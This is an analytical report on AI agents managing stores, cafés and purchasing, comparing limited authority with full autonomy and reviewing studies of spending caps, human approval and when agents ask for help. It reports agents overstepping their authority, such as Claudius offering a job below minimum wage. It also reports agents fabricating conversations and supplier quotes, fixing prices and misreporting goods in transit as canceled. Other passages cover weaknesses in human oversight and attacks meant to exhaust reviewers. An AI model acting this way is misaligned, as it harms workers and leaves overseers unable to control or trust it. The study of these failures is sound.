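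The quantities were odd too. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one mistake, and Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* adds too many toilet seat covers and a lack of window displays. Candles don't spoil quickly, so a shop can sell the extras slowly, but until they sell they take up cash and shelf space that a shop losing money can badly need.

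Luna was also too optimistic about profit. Less than two weeks after the opening, it said it could turn a profit in three months, but the founders called this unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By mid-August, four months after it opened, the shop had made sales but no profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report from the news site SFGate of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

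In the best-documented failure, Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

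Luna found the policy when people told it to look, so the policy was still in its memory and a bigger memory wouldn't have helped much. Luna needed a reminder to look, such as a program that sends an alert after the third late arrival. A purchasing agent could fail in the same way with a supplier that is late on 17 of 23 deliveries, even if the contract clearly allows the company to switch. Agents in the simulated startup also wrote sensible rules about bad clients and then broke them.

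### Which decisions people reviewed

Andon Labs describes these businesses as highly autonomous, and Petersson says they have zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). The dismissal doesn't fit that description, because people raised the problem, told the agent where to look and made the final decision.

Andon Labs had sensible reasons to step in. The company, not Luna, formally employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that no one's livelihood depends on the agent's judgment alone. At the café, Hanna Petersson said the company would have intervened if Mona had offered poor pay. The café also passed a check by Swedish labor authorities, but given Andon Labs' backing, the result is weak evidence of how an agent would treat staff by itself.

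Purchases seem to get much less review. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website written in Luna's voice, states that most decisions happen without human input and that the agent asks a "Board" when it gets stuck. It says the agent researched and approved several orders in one week, including tinned seafood and greeting cards. The post responds to someone who had asked for logs of which decisions were human. An agent's own description is a poor substitute for those logs, especially when agents have invented conversations and meetings. A dated list of every order and who approved it would show how much humans are involved in purchasing.

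Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna controls stock, prices and dealings with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Such staff also correct errors that the agent can't see, as the café's baristas did when they found 120 eggs but no stove to cook them on. Without human staff, an agent would probably do worse than the shop and café have done.

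### How far the real businesses can guide a company

An agent's specific errors are better evidence of bad management than its losses. Buying eggs that a café can't cook, for example, is a mistake whoever the manager is. Losses alone don't prove that an agent manages badly, because many new cafés and boutiques run by people also lose money in their first months, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The results also depend on the choice of location and, in Luna's case, on a three-year lease it couldn't cancel.

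The customers were also unusual. Many came because an AI ran the place, which brought in sales an ordinary shop wouldn't get but also attracted people who wanted to trick the agent. Anthropic's employees started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. A wholesaler with a long-term business relationship has less reason to trick an agent, though a dishonest one has more to gain from it.

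Andon Labs and Anthropic's testers look for failures, and a story about 3,000 gloves spreads more widely than one about a week of correct orders. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except marketing for Andon Labs. Even if that is too harsh, the stories that reach the press are not a fair sample of the agents' decisions, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many orders went right.

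The models also changed during the experiments, and newer ones have come out since. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were recent when they took over, but the results don't show the limit of what agents can do in December 2026. A better model or database might reduce memory problems. The problem of handing over goods at a locked door at 5 a.m. may be harder to fix, because the agent has to know facts about the building that nobody wrote down.

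None of these businesses faced a serious supply disruption. The café ran out of bread and buns while its suppliers were working normally, so the café itself caused the shortages. If its bakery closed for a week, Mona would need to find another one, open an account and change the menu. It did the first two well when it set up the café. Mona would also have to keep track of which orders the closed bakery still owed and which ones it had already replaced, the kind of task it handled worst.

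Andon Labs could test this without waiting for a real closure. It could ask the bakery to stop deliveries for a week without warning the agent, then count how many sandwiches the café failed to sell and how much bread arrived afterward. Running the same test at a similar café with a human manager, or with a simple ordering rule, would show how much of the loss came from the agent. For ordinary weeks, alternating between Mona and the rule for bread orders would be enough.

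## How failures under limited authority differ from failures under full autonomy

In the most direct test of a limit on agents' authority, Long and colleagues gave each agent in their beer game a fixed budget and blocked any order it couldn't afford. The cap cut Llama 4 Maverick's average cost by 41%, GPT-4o mini's by 39% and GPT-5 mini's by a quarter, but Qwen-3 4B's by only 3%. Llama's results also became more consistent, with the standard deviation between runs falling from 46% of the mean to 37%.

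### How a cap stops panic orders

Suppose a retailer runs out of beer while 20 cases are on the way, and its agent orders 60 more. The wholesaler treats the 60 as real demand, empties its own stock and orders even more from the distributor. If the retailer has money for only 15 cases, the companies up the chain react much less. A spending limit helps less with a model that rarely over-orders during a shortage, which probably explains Qwen's small saving.

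Average costs understate the cap's benefit. In a 25-week game, it cut Qwen's mean cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. The worst run with a cap cost about 1,570, slightly less than the average run without one. Long and colleagues don't explain why the cap reduced Qwen's mean cost by 22% here but 3% elsewhere in the paper, so neither figure is very dependable. The cap also didn't make up for a bad ordering policy. Agents trained separately for each echelon did worse than untrained ones, with or without a cap.

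Long and colleagues set the cap at twice the amount customers would buy over the whole game, which a real company wouldn't know in advance. Customers bought 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week for the other 21, or 184 in total, so the cap was 368 if each case costs one unit of money. By the same rule, a company that expected sales to stay at 4 a week would have set the cap at 200, only 16 more than customers went on to buy. The researchers warn that a tight cap can stop an agent from responding to a real shock.

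### Where a fixed cap fails

Take the retailer that sells 4 units a day, waits four days for deliveries and aims for a total of 20 units in stock and on order. Its owner caps orders at 10 units a day. If the agent orders 7 units a day instead of 4 for five days, it buys 15 too many, almost four days' sales, without reaching the cap. Some agents in the typhoon experiment over-ordered in small steps like these.

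Now suppose a large customer confirms that sales will double to 8 a day from tomorrow. The target rises to 4 × 8 + 4 = 36. The shop has 16 units in stock and on order, so it should order 20, but the cap allows only 10 and delays the other 10. From then on the shop sells 8 a day and can order 10, so it closes the gap by 2 units a day and reaches its target on the sixth day. This is the same cap that allowed the shop to order 15 units it didn't need.

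Changing the cap doesn't solve this, because a lower cap would delay the shop even longer after the spike and a higher one would allow larger mistakes on ordinary days. The company could limit stock plus outstanding orders to, say, 25 units. That would stop the slow over-ordering on its second day, but it would still block the order for the spike, so somebody would have to decide whether demand has really changed. No upper limit prevents under-ordering, such as forgetting to order bread.

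Ordinary software can also exceed a fixed order limit during a disruption, so an order above the limit doesn't necessarily mean the model is faulty. In Amar's simulation, the scripted order-up-to rule exceeded the 60-unit truck limit at the factory and the supplier when refilling their stock after the fire. Not all of those orders were sensible, because the rule heavily amplified demand. A company that doesn't want to reject such orders automatically has to send them to a person.

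### What full autonomy adds

An agent with limited authority mostly makes mistakes that a purchasing manager would recognize. It orders the wrong quantity, treats an unusual case as routine, or gives a person the wrong facts when handing over a problem, as one agent did when it reported goods in transit as canceled. An agent that runs a whole business can make these mistakes and several others.

| | Limited authority | Full autonomy |
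| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong | Wrong quantities, missed exceptions, poor handovers | The same, plus forgotten commitments, drifting goals, manipulation by outsiders and misconduct |
| How long an error lasts | Until the next review, or until the extra stock sells | Up to several months |
| How far it spreads | One kind of decision, but also to suppliers | Prices, staff, customers and cash as well |
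| Who notices | The person who approves or uses the work | Staff or customers, if anyone |
| Whether people can undo it | Easily, before an order goes out | Often only in part |

The clearest difference is that errors last longer under full autonomy. Under limited authority, a buyer can reject a bad draft order the same day. In the simulated online store, one agent stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left because it had recorded the wrong end date, and Andon Market's agent failed to apply its own attendance policy for months. Nobody was responsible for checking the date or the policy, so the agents kept making decisions based on their mistakes.

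Limited authority reduces the spread of errors less than it seems to. It confines an error to one kind of decision, but the effects can still reach other companies. The beer-game agents could only place orders, and they still caused large swings at every company above them in the supply chain.

An agent with one power restricted can still fail through its others. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius couldn't buy anything without a person, but customers could still cost the shop money through refunds and credits. Anthropic also describes cases in which the agent exceeded its role. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone, and offered $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for its supervising agent, it accepted an unsupported claim about how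 other employees had voted, then announced that a staff member called Mihir was the real chief executive.

People caught and reversed both mistakes more easily because the conversations took place on the company's Slack. If an agent had promised a supplier a year of orders in a private email, the company might not have found out until the first invoice arrived.

Authority is probably not the only cause of the extra failures, since agents that run businesses also work for longer and deal with more outsiders. An agent that only picks order quantities has nobody to lie to, but one that negotiates contracts does, even if it can't spend more than $500. Negotiating agents with limited authority may therefore also fix prices and invent quotes, as agents did in the simulated businesses. A limit on each purchase also wouldn't stop a fake supplier from tricking the same agent repeatedly, unless there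 was a limit on total spending too.

### Human approval when supply stops

Suppose a buyer normally checks 20 unusual orders a day and spends six minutes on each. Then a port closes and the number rises to 200. Even if the buyer does nothing else for eight hours, that leaves 2.4 minutes per order. If one order in ten is wrong and the buyer misses 40% of the wrong ones, the number of bad orders that go out rises from about one a day to eight. That assumes the buyer is as accurate in 2.4 minutes as in six.

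People who approve an agent's actions one by one could plausibly miss 40% of those that exceed its instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven, and an automated reviewer let through about 46%.

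A third group set standing rules in advance and did worst, letting through about 60% of unwanted actions. For each type of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. A purchasing policy that sends every large order to a manager could fail the same way. "Never" rules would have blocked more unwanted actions, but they would also have blocked some that the user wanted, just as a cap can block a justified order.

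Yan's participants weren't professional buyers, and they were looking for unrequested actions rather than wrong quantities. Buyers might do better because they know their products, or worse because an order for 60 cases instead of 40 is easy to overlook.

People also tend to trust suggestions too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes automation bias, accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, being more likely to agree with a suggestion seen before forming a view of one's own. A buyer could reduce anchoring by writing down a rough quantity before opening the agent's draft, but this takes time and is probably the first step a buyer would skip in a crisis.

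The evidence on time pressure comes from other kinds of work. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which roughly 400 participants (a figure from the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*) recommended jokes to simulated customers, with or without an algorithm's advice. They were more willing to follow the advice when customers arrived quickly. A good algorithm improved their recommendations, while a poor one made them slightly worse than they were with no algorithm. Choosing jokes is very different from buying parts, but companies face a similar risk during a disruption, when buyers may rely on an agent more just as its orders get worse.

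*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested AI advice in pathology and found that time pressure didn't make people accept wrong advice more often, but they relied on the AI more heavily and their errors appeared to become more serious. The equivalent in purchasing might be a buyer who notices that an order for 50 units is too high but cuts it only to 40, when 10 would have been enough.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is only a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. It recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals, and testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals that software blocks before they take effect. For example, a purchasing department could add ten wrong orders to the queue in a normal week and ten during a port closure. If buyers caught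 eight in the normal week and four during the closure, the company would know it couldn't rely on approval alone in a crisis.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approving every action already strains reviewers. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the actions that are uncertain or high-impact. This should work well in ordinary weeks, but when a main supplier's factory burns down, a large share of orders become both uncertain and high-impact. The same report mentions research on attacks designed to tire reviewers out or hide behind harmless summaries, so a dishonest supplier might also take advantage of an overloaded buyer.

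Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This partial oversight may be a better use of attention than approving everything. But unlike a programmer, who can usually reverse a bad edit, a buyer may have to pay for a bad order once it has shipped.

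### Whether agents ask for help

Sending only uncertain orders to a person requires an agent that can tell which orders are uncertain. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when it should ask. If the agent is right with probability $p$ and a wrong decision costs $c_w$, acting alone has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$. Asking a person costs $c_\ell$ in working time. The agent should therefore ask whenever

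$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If a check costs $20 and a wrong order costs $200, the agent should ask when it is less than 90% sure. In a shortage, a wrong order might cost $2,000, which raises the threshold to 99%. The agent should then ask about almost everything, and the buyer's queue grows. If the queue delays other urgent work and raises the cost of each check to $100, the threshold falls to 95%.

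The formula assumes that the person always corrects the mistake. If the person misses a share $m$ of wrong orders, asking is less useful and the threshold becomes

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{(1-m)\,c_w}$$

If a check costs $20, an error costs $200 and the buyer misses 40% of errors, the confidence level below which an agent should ask for a check drops from 90% to about 83%. A tired buyer misses more errors, so the agent should ask a tired buyer less often than a fresh one, even though the tired buyer's company may be in more trouble.

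Current practice is far from such fine adjustments. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on several kinds of decision, including predicting whether guests would cancel hotel bookings. They estimated the accuracy at which each model asked for help half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5 mini and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini would therefore act with little more than an even chance of being right, while Llama 4 Maverick would send its buyer many sound orders. Model size didn't predict the threshold, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in two-thirds of the combinations of model and condition.

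GPT-5 mini correctly chose whether to ask in 65% of cases, and in 87% when it was told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking and was allowed to reason for longer. Extra training brought a small Qwen model to almost 100%. But each case included an estimate, based on past data, of how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Without that estimate, the trained model's score fell to about 84%, and it made up accuracy figures. A fire or port closure makes past data a poor guide, so an ordering agent may lack a reliable estimate when it most needs one.

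An agent may also not notice that it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 coding and database tasks. Agents could get the details by asking a simulated person. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% within three attempts when it had every detail, but only 39% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. Opus asked about 61% of the missing or obscured details, and GPT-5.4 asked about 23%.

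The drop in success is so large partly because one missing detail was enough to fail a task. An agent that finds each of four gaps with a probability of 80% finds all four only 41% of the time. A purchase order can fail in the same way if only the part number is wrong. These models date from early 2026, and Trinh and colleagues improved a smaller model through training, so newer agents may well ask better questions.

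In the same benchmark, Opus found 11% of the gaps when it had only the task description and couldn't explore the data. It had to start working before it could discover most of what it didn't know. An ordering agent may likewise not realize until the middle of a closure that it doesn't know which backup supplier can deliver. A company therefore can't answer all of the agent's questions beforehand.

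A person then has to answer the agent's questions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a person takes to respond and regain control, what information the agent passes on, and what the agent does in the meantime. For a stock order, the person needs at least the current stock, the backlog, every open order and the agent's reason for asking. If nobody answers, the formula used when a model call fails could also place the order.

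### The cost of waiting for a person

Human approval can also make an order worse. People also over-order in a crisis, as more than a fifth of the players in Sterman and Dogan's beer game did. Joo and colleagues cite an experiment by Rong and others in which the factory's capacity fell at random. Some players over-reacted so strongly that order swings grew toward the retailer, the reverse of the usual bullwhip effect. An anxious manager might increase a sensible order instead of reducing a bad one, which is a good reason to apply the spending cap to the manager as well.

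Frequent small corrections by human approvers may not improve an agent's orders. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study of forecasts at four supply-chain companies, in which small manual changes tended to reduce accuracy while larger ones tended to improve it. Approvers may do better to change an order only when they have a strong reason.

Waiting for approval can also use up the time a company has to respond. In the typhoon experiment, a two-day wait would have left no time for useful extra orders, though the loss would have been small because even the best response saved little. A delay costs much more when several companies want the same scarce goods. If a factory burns down and its customers all turn to one backup supplier, a company that waits over a weekend for approval may get nothing.

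Companies can avoid some of that delay by approving a response before the disruption. They could choose backup suppliers and set a higher cap that takes effect only when the port authority announces a closure. The agent could then act at once within those limits, without having to decide whether an emergency had begun. Such a plan won't cover every disruption. A higher cap also allows larger mistakes, so a person should still review the orders afterward.

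### Studies that change only the authority

No study seems to have tested the same model on the same disruption both with limited authority and in charge of a whole business. The comparison therefore relies on separate experiments with different models, often small ones in the ordering games and large ones in the simulated businesses. Some of the apparent effect of authority could come from differences in the model or the task.

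A few experiments vary authority more narrowly. Long and colleagues tested the same models with and without a cap, but never interrupted supply. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to set five levels of autonomy in the beer game. Autonomy was only weakly linked to each company's costs. More autonomy helped the companies nearer the factory and hurt those nearer the customer. If that result replicates, a company might reasonably give a factory's agent more autonomy than a shop's. But a prompt telling an agent to consult someone is a weaker constraint than software that requires it to.

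Baek and colleagues' classroom experiment comes closest to comparing limited authority with full autonomy. The AI system, demand and deliveries stayed the same while the person's role changed. Participants did better when they decided every order than when they could only advise the AI now and then, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

In the problem where a quarter of orders never arrived, participants who made the final decision ordered well above the AI's recommendations in the later periods. Some who could only advise the AI told it to "ignore the in-transit inventory". But on that problem alone, people and AI together scored only 0.022 higher than the better of the two working separately, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
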